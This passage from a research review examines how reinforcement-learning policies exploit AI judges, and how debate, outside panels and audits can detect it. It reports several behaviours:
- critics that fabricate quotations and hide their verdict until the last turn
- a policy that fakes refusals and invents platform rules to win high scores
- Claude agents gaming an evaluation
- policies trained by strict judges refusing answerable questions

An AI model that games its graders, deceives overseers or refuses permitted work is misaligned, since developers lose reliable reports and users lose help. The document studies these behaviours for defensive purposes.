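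Some of the steadiness may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so after the same number of steps the solver had been under much less pressure to exploit the judge. Slower training would not obviously explain the higher peak. The peak for the answer key comes from a single run, so the 45% is rough.

The critic can help because checking a specific objection is easier than searching a whole solution for errors. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of a product and answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The solver's method required a cubic equation to have three positive roots, but the solver had only ensured that the cubic's derivative had real roots. The critic pointed out that the cubic has just one real root at the solver's chosen value. Given this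 claim to examine, the judge rejected the answer.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge sooner than it had the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge had achieved with a critic. The extra reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

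Both accounts predict that a policy will exploit a weakened judge faster, because weakening the judge both lowers its accuracy and widens the gap. The main experiment can't distinguish the two accounts either. It used one starting policy, so it shows that exploitation happens when a policy overtakes its judge, but not that overtaking causes it.

### When the critic misleads the judge

A critic that earns reward by persuading the judge can exploit the judge too. In early runs without word limits, the critiques grew long and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also keep a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads the critic to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts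 the players.

Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capitals and objected to ambiguous wording in the problems. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but later rarely conceded anything, because conceding earned no reward. Against the weakened judge, it made up quotations from the solver and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

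Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw the critic mislead the judge on a larger scale. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems in the MATH dataset, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In their longer debates, the solver proposed a solution, the critic responded, the solver replied and the critic had the last word. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to write at first that "the proposal appears correct" and then declare it incorrect in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

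After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver's accuracy still kept rising, and ended up higher than with the judge alone and lower than with true answers as the reward. The previous section's rule for random errors is consistent with this, because a judge that accepted only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones would still have a positive Youden's J (0.15).

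The same tactics worked, more slowly, on a judge that was the same model as the debaters, so the critic didn't need to be more capable than the judge. Wells and colleagues blame the debate rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. They present the results as an illustration, since the published curves come from one random seed and they had put more work into the debate prompts than the judge-only prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly mastered the dataset before training and that a length limit restricted its reasoning.

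Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating many answers and selecting those that scored best. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but optimizing the critic as well as the solver added little. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debate against a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. The difference in method may explain these conflicting results. Selection can only pick among things the model already does, as Wells and colleagues point out, while reinforcement learning can gradually teach the model new tricks that a fixed critic can't counter.

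A policy that surpasses its judge might make debate work better, because the same model also serves as the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify rather than summarize. The second condition may be harder to meet. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key, it learned to classify solutions well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

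### Crossing policies with judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tried to distinguish between the two accounts using its twelve pairings of policy and judge. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and most judges were Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with up to 8 billion parameters. None of the judges was given a reference answer.

The study measured the depth of exploitation by a "fooled fraction":

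h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training, and FPR is its rate later. If a judge accepts 26.5% of wrong answers at first and 86% later, h is 0.595 / 0.735, or about 0.81. This means that training the policy has reduced the share of wrong answers the judge rejects by about 81%, from 73.5% to 14%.

To measure the gap, the study compared the judge's AUC on the policy's answers with the policy's own accuracy, both before training:

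gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

In 11 of the 12 pairings the judge was at least as large as the policy, so a large gap here means the judge has a large lead over the policy. The gap account predicts that a larger lead will make exploitation slower and shallower. In two comparisons, chosen before most of the experiments were run, the pairing with the larger lead had the smaller judge.

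| Policy and judge | Judge's lead | Steps until h reached 0.5 | h late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

Both comparisons were evidence against the gap account. In the first, the judge with the larger lead failed about 3.5 times sooner and eventually accepted far more wrong answers. The second comparison, in the lower two rows, showed the same pattern with a smaller difference.

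Across all 12 pairings, the fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so more accurate judges tended to be fooled less. Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. Twelve pairings are too few to establish that AUC is a better predictor than the gap, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. Neither measure was clearly correlated with the speed of exploitation.

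A judge's size did not reliably predict how easily it could be exploited. Within each family the larger judge was harder to exploit, but among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters grading the smaller policy, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

Four judges graded both policies, which is the study's closest approximation to a fixed judge grading an improving policy. Before training, the larger policy solved 61% of the problems and the smaller one 33%, so under the gap account, the larger one should exploit the same judge more deeply. It did so with only one of the four judges, and by a small margin (0.41 against 0.37). However, all four judges had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers than on the smaller one's, so the study's measure of a judge's accuracy depends partly on the policy.

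The study can't settle what happens when the judge is clearly weaker than the policy. Only one judge, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, was smaller than its policy, and the two had almost the same ability: the judge solved 58.5% of the problems and the policy solved 61%. The fooled fraction reached 0.98 with this judge, but it had already reached 0.97 with a Qwen2.5 judge of the policy's own size, so a gap in ability could hardly have raised it further. The smaller judge also came from a different model generation and used a different prompt template. To settle the question, someone would have to train policies that outperform several judges of differing accuracy by similarly large margins.

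The judges in this study also answered only "Yes" or "No", without reasoning, so the results may not hold for a judge that works through a solution. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can also have a specific weakness. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy against seven judges that did have reference answers. The policy first picked up the trick with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor. The researchers had to teach the policy the tricks beforehand, because it almost never produced them unprompted. Still, their result suggests that neither account is complete, since a flaw in the judge matters only if the policy produces answers that exploit it often enough for training to reinforce them.

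### Why a weaker supervisor can still help

Supporters of the gap account can point to Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, who estimated how often a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role it played. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer) / 400))

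They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They modeled skill at a game as flat until a system is capable enough to play at all, then rising linearly with general ability, then leveling off. The table gives the estimated success rates when the stronger model is 400 points ahead in general ability, a gap at which people would prefer its answers to the weaker model's about 91% of the time.

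| Game | The overseer has to | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the debater who is arguing for the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

These figures already assume the best possible chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. The figure for debate is also worse than it looks, because a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

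The curves behind the estimates give the gap account less support. In debate, more capable judges succeeded more often, but a given judge did no worse with more capable debaters, presumably because the debater arguing for the truth improved as well. The judge-accuracy account predicts this for a fixed judge. The wargames showed the same pattern. In the code game, stronger attackers won more often, but only because more of their planted faults worked, and they were no better at hiding the ones that did. Engels and colleagues only prompted their models to play against the overseer, so their results don't show what a policy would learn over many rounds of training.

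Research on weak-to-strong generalisation also suggests that a weaker supervisor may be useful. In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2, a far weaker model, and GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on the tasks, as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts. This is possible because the stronger model doesn't copy all of the weaker model's mistakes.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which mistakes a student copies from its supervisors, for students simple enough to analyse exactly. In one of their examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better where the supervisors' largest error is a kind it can't represent and so can't learn. A developer can find out which situation applies from a limited number of correct labels,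 but not from the supervisors' accuracy alone or from any amount of unlabelled data.

Later work measures success by the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the student does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if the student reaches its own full ability. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week adapting earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small Qwen models. A team of Claude agents recovered 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic reports that the agents gamed the evaluation in ways it had not expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains did not carry over to production.

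However, a student in weak-to-strong training learns from labels on examples it can't change, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning writes the answers that the judge grades, so it can drift towards answers that the judge wrongly grades highly. In the judge-only runs by Kenton and colleagues, the policy first surpassed its judge and then drifted in this way. A judge that could solve 66.7% of the problems helped the policy reach 72.6%, but further training on the same judge's verdicts made the policy worse.

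A weaker model might therefore be more useful for giving advice than scores. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model wrote critiques of a stronger model's answers. The researchers kept the better critiques and trained the stronger model to answer the way it did when it could see them. This improved its performance on instruction-following tasks and graduate science questions. A critique only has to suggest a useful change, so the weak model doesn't need to know whether the final answer is right.

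### From mathematics to medicine and law

All the training runs above in which a policy or critic exploited its judge used mathematics problems with one checkable answer. They show that a policy can surpass its judge and keep improving for a time, but can then learn to exploit it, and that a restricted critic can delay or prevent the exploitation. No comparable training runs exist for discharge summaries or legal memos.

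Policies will probably exploit their judges on expert work too, since imitating a satisfied reviewer and sounding confident don't depend on mathematics. Sounding right also helps a policy more on expert tasks, because the judge often has no calculation to redo. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones when a question has no objective answer.

It is less clear that debate would help. In the problem about the cubic, the judge could check the critic's objection by algebra. But suppose the solver recommends 780 mEq of bicarbonate, and the critic objects that correcting the imbalance so fast is dangerous and that 150 is the usual amount. A judge with no knowledge of the safe dose has to choose between the two answers. If the solver recommended 150 instead, the critic would earn its reward by arguing that the standard formula gives 780, and the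 judge would be no better able to spot the error.

Law falls in between. In the Thai bar exam question, a critic could point out that an answer never cites Section 1023/1, and a judge with the statute could confirm both the omission and what the section says. But the judge could not look up whether the omission should leave the candidate with one mark or seven, because the examiners disagreed. A critic might also need more than 150 words to explain why a provision governs a dispute.

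Without an answer key, a developer also has trouble telling whether the training worked. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the correct answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on tasks without checkable answers and measured them with a stronger "gold-standard" judge. Only the policies trained by judges that reason before grading scored well. But they did so by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also worked on a common chat benchmark and on judges as strong as GPT-4.1. A stronger judge can share the weakness that the policy learned to exploit, so a developer in medicine or law would still need experts to grade some of the trained policy's answers. Those experts should check the facts rather than rely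 on their impression of an answer, because the policy has had a lot of practice at making its answers look good.

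## Checking for judge exploitation during training

A policy's reward rises both when it improves and when it exploits its judge, so a developer needs some measure of quality that training doesn't reward. Four checks can supply one. They are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Re-measure the judge's error rates on the current policy's answers.
2. Test the policy on hidden questions with known answers that never enter training.
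3. Have judges that the policy has never trained against score a sample of its answers.
4. Have experts audit answers that the judge has only recently begun to accept.

### Current answers and hidden questions

A judge's error rates go out of date because training changes the answers it grades. *EvoRS* (2026), which deals with rewards for open-ended tasks, therefore argues that developers must test a judge on answers written during training as well as on a fixed set. This requires little beyond computation if some training questions have answer keys. Every 10 training steps, Lyu and colleagues had the policy answer 100 problems twice. They counted how many of the 200 answers used a given trick and were wrong, but were still accepted by the judge. They measured the rise in this count from step 0 to avoid treating the judge's initial mistakes as exploitation.

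Small samples can hide a gradual change. If 60 of 200 sampled answers are wrong and the judge accepts half of those, its false-positive rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) avoided this by logging the correctness of all 25,600 answers in each run. The judge's stated probabilities of correctness were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of exploitation.

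Grading new questions with the training judge can't rule out that the policy is exploiting that judge. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), scores on held-out questions rose along with the training reward, but the same judge gave both. If the policy had learned a trick that worked on any question, both would also have risen. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't yet compared the judge with humans or other judges, and it treats the judge's reliability as an open question.

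Hidden questions with known answers measure the policy directly, but the result depends on how the developer samples the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of 12 pairings of policy and judge, which looked like learning. On 200 hidden problems, two of the policies improved by 13 and 23 points when their answers were sampled at random, but by only 0.4 and 3.5 points when they gave their most likely answer. The smaller changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Training had mostly made the policies give their most likely answers more often. A developer should sample answers the same way the finished model will.

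Testing on hidden questions also misses mistakes that a policy has memorized for particular training questions. Yue and Vance found that judges accepted wrong answers from their own policies more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but 3 points on new ones. Changes in style, however, carried over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

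### Losses that averages hide

A developer can't rely on overall accuracy and refusal rates to check for judge exploitation. In Yue and Vance's experiments, those figures didn't reveal that training with a strict judge had led Llama 3.1 8B to refuse to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could have named correctly.

The judge could probably identify many of these capitals too. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but at its strictest setting it accepted only answers it rated above 98%. The developer needed this setting because the default accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to answer "I don't know".

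Rejecting just four correct training answers can make a policy refuse most questions in a category. In a version of Yue and Vance's hand-edited grader based on a stricter judge, when the grader accepted all twelve correct training answers about former-state capitals, Llama refused 31% of questions about unseen ones. When the grader rejected four of the twelve, Llama refused 85%. The policies also differed more between categories than their judges did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, while the policy trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

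The problem extended beyond capitals to new questions asking which country something is in. Llama policies trained by strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions of this kind that they had previously answered confidently and correctly. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

Yue and Vance recommend auditing the judge by category before training. The developer collects answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, or that experts have marked correct, and counts how many the judge rejects in each category. If the judge rejects most of the answers in one category, the policy will probably stop answering questions in that category. After training, the developer should also break down the policy's refusals by category.

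A random hidden set is poorly suited to this. Only 17 of the 750 training questions were about former states, so a random sample of 200 would contain four or five. The developer has to think of the categories first, then write extra questions for each. Yue and Vance wrote their list of 270 former states only after noticing that judges rejected correct answers about them. The categories might be specialties or rare diseases in medicine, and jurisdictions in law.

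A developer may not need a judge to teach a model when to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance also sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy and rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 of the 32 matched it. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On new questions, this method did about as well as training with the answer key, and the policies still answered about nine in ten of the former-state capitals they knew. The method worked less well where the policy was often confidently wrong, so the developer still needs some labelled answers to choose the cut-off.

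### Judges the policy has never met

Long answers to medical or scientific questions often have no answer key, so the reference has to come from other judges or from experts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric rewards in medicine and science, and used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones before training. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

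Every 25 training steps, the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, because those show what the policy is currently learning:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums run over all criteria and questions, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel models reject it, and 0 otherwise.

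Suppose the judge newly credits an answer to the bicarbonate question with recommending about 150 mEq (weight 1.0), explaining why the first correction is only partial (0.7), and mentioning the risk of correcting too fast (0.9). If all three panel models reject only the first credit, the exploitation rate is 1.0 / 2.6, or 38%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
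| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine. HealthBench scores, from a different grader, supported the panel's findings. Under the weak judge, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277. Under the strong judge, they reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

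The rise under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation than the steady 15–21% under the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on other answers, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of 0.80, about the same as each panel model and the panel's unanimous verdict. The panel may therefore be wrong when it disagrees with the strong judge. A constant level of panel error would not explain a 26-point rise, but the rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, so developers should track the number of false credits as well.

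The measure also misses criteria that the training judge wrongly credited at the previous checkpoint and still credits, and correct answers that the judge now rejects. If even one panel model shares the judge's mistake, the measure doesn't count that criterion either.

### Three ways to earn false credit

Language models sorted the 53,447 false credits from all four runs into three kinds. The examples in the table are hypothetical and use the bicarbonate rubric.

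| What the judge does | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer shows the calculation but omits the lower, safer dose |
| Credits something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The answer advises repeat blood tests, and the judge infers a warning about correcting too fast |
| Matches the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The answer recommends "a cautious dose", and the judge accepts it as 150 mEq |

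The weak judge produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one. A test before training would have understated the difference, because on the untrained policy's answers the weak judge wrongly credited about twice as many criteria as the strong one in medicine and less than four times as many in science. The three kinds of false credit occurred in almost the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions hardly changed during training. A developer could therefore write better criteria from the start by splitting compound ones and stating exact doses. This wouldn't help when the judge lacks the knowledge to check a claim.

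### Deciding when to stop

Panel grading takes three calls to expensive models for every answer at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs only the policy and the rubrics. They call it the self-internalization gap, and compute it as follows:

1. Show the policy each question together with its rubric, and have it write ten answers.
2. Compute how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in the prompt, and again with only the question.
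3. Subtract the first log-probability from the second, divide by the answer's length and average over all answers.

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy can see the rubric. A gap of −0.1 means that each token is about 10% less probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy is learning to answer without the rubric as it would with it. This is a useful target because the untrained policy already did well when it could see the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave it 0.75 out of 1 with the rubric and 0.25 without.

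Within each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run. In the weak-judge medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the reward peaked. The benefit was modest, and each configuration had only one training run. The signal also depends on the policy being able to write a good answer when it sees the rubric. If it lacks the medical knowledge to do so, moving closer to those answers is not much of an improvement.

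### When the rubric omits what matters

The strong judge's policy did what the rubrics asked, but its answers got worse in other ways. When the panel compared the trained policy with the original using the rubrics, it preferred the trained one on 85.8% of medical questions. When the same models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also scored both policies from 1 to 7:

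| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy could raise its score by adding material, and its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It met more of the criteria about what to include (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those about what to avoid.

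The shortened bicarbonate rubric has the same weakness. An answer that offered 780 mEq and 150 mEq as equally good options could meet nearly every criterion, because none deducts marks for endorsing the dangerous dose. A judge that applied the rubric more accurately would still give this answer a high score.

Mahmoud and colleagues haven't shown that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline, since they didn't train a policy on better-balanced rubrics. The instructions for judging without a rubric also told the models to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That rule is sensible in medicine, but it builds in some of the preference for the original policy. Physicians did not compare the two policies. Still, a developer who only checked whether the judge applied the rubric correctly would have missed the loss of accuracy. At least some outside judges or experts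 should assess the answers without the rubric.

### Answers that fool outside judges too

Outside judges miss exploitation when the policy finds a trick that also works on them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports an example. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, used them to train policies, and then had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results. When the small judges reasoned before grading, the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the policies climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

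One instruction asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. A Llama 3.1 8B policy replied that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It added a line suggesting that its response had ended, praised the refusal as correct and made up a rule banning the request. Liu and colleagues read over 100 of the policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the grading prompt several times to warn the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, about it, but the strategy still worked.

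The same policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. Anyone who read a single answer would have seen that the policy was refusing to do the task. A developer who saw only the score might have taken it as independent confirmation, because the benchmark used a different judge, different questions and a different grading format.

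It is therefore worth reading a few dozen answers at each checkpoint before paying for an expert audit, especially after a sudden jump in scores. If the answers look reasonable, experts are needed to check them. They can save time by concentrating on answers or criteria that the judge has newly accepted, which are also the ones used to calculate the exploitation rate. If a trick appears in 1% of the newly accepted answers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, though the expert still has to recognize it.

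Experts disagree with one another, so they would reject some of the judge's accepted answers even without exploitation. A developer can allow for this by mixing in answers that the judge accepted before training, without telling the experts which are which. If the experts reject 15% of the old answers and 35% of the new ones, the judge's acceptances have become less reliable. Auditing only accepted answers would miss the capitals that the policy had stopped giving, so the experts should also see a sample of refusals and rejected answers.

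### Testing the checks on known faults

Methods for detecting exploitation are hard to test on an ordinary training run because nobody knows exactly when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by deliberately biasing the judge. They added 0.5 to the normal rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They also tracked the normal score separately, so they could see when the policy began to get the bonus without improving.

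Exploitation began in six of eight runs. For each, the table shows the odds ratio between using the feature and doing the task well during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions, words of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
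| Following instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions, a set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Policies seem to start exploiting a judge's bias sooner when the feature the judge favors often appears in good answers, because training then reinforces the feature along with the good answers. Six runs are too few to establish this, but they show that finding no exploitation at step 300 is weak evidence that there will be none at step 500.

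Much of the damage did not show up on general benchmarks. The policy rewarded for self-praise on health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus. The policy rewarded for blessings scored 43.2 on HealthBench, but its Arena-Hard score of 10.7 was about the same as the unbiased policy's 10.6.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether language models could tell from the training logs when exploitation began. The logs contained the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in all three health runs. An agent that could compare early and late answers and run its own calculations detected it in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't show how often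 the agent would raise a false alarm. Real judges also have several biases at once, which may be harder to spot than a single planted one.

### Checking a judge before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared imperfect graders with an exact one. The task was to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. The program bases each decision on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. Another program can try every combination to find the smallest sets of features that guarantee the decision, so it can score exactly whether an explanation names the right features.

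One imperfect grader checked only whether the named features were enough to guarantee the decision, so naming all ten always passed. During training, the grader's score rose to 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. In one late example, the policy named eight features when three had determined the decision. This padding resembles the long medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, because both rewards gave credit for added material and deducted little or nothing when it was irrelevant.

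Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each grader's "selection error", the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. This error is 0 for a perfect grader and 0.5 for one that guesses.

| What the grader checks | Selection error | True score after training (0.73 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, exactly | 0 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Everything, but confuses similar features | 0.03 | 0.81–0.84 |
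| Whether the right features appear, ignoring extra ones | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Everything, but misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Whether the features are enough | 0.21 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The last grader did less harm than its selection error suggests because it soon gave every answer full marks, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from. In all ten runs on a second implementation, policies trained with the grader that checked whether the features were enough ended with a lower true score than policies trained with the exact grader. The shortfall was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. The audit can therefore be used to detect a risk of damage, but not to predict its size. A language-model grader with a selection error of 0.09 did no measurable harm, though that was a single run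 and the grader only had to identify which features an explanation named.

For a given selection error, graders that scored explanations too high did more harm than graders that scored them too low. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore advise developers to prefer a pessimistic grader when they have to choose. That advice calls for caution, because on the former-state capitals, training with a strict judge led the policy to stop answering. The access-control policy had no reward for declining to answer, so that experiment couldn't have shown this problem.

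In Liu and colleagues' study, a training judge's agreement with a stronger judge did not predict training results well. The table shows each training judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Training judge | Alpha | GPT-OSS-120B's final view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | poor |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | poor |
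| 8B, reasoning, not shown GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 0.86 | poor |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 0.86 | very good |

The last two judges had the same agreement, but the policies trained against them had very different scores. Even the "very good" policies earned their scores with fake refusals, so none of the alphas was evidence that a judge was safe to train against.

A less accurate judge can also be more useful. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and science questions, using either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings agreed with the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than the true-or-false verdicts did in all four settings, but produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With a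 weaker judge, the ratings produced the better policy in only three of eight.

This is probably because ratings can separate answers that would get the same true-or-false verdict, so fewer groups are fully tied. The policy learns nothing from a fully tied group. Grading all the criteria in a single call saved computation but produced more ties, and it gave the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

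Zhang and colleagues also found that asking for the verdict before the written critique gave the best results in 12 of 16 comparisons, perhaps because a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. Most of the differences were small, and they may partly reflect the preferences of GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the finished policies. A developer could choose a format for a particular task by training briefly with each one and having experts grade the results. A brief trial would probably miss a late exploit, such as the fake refusals that increased sharply only after 700 steps, so the checks have to continue through the full run.
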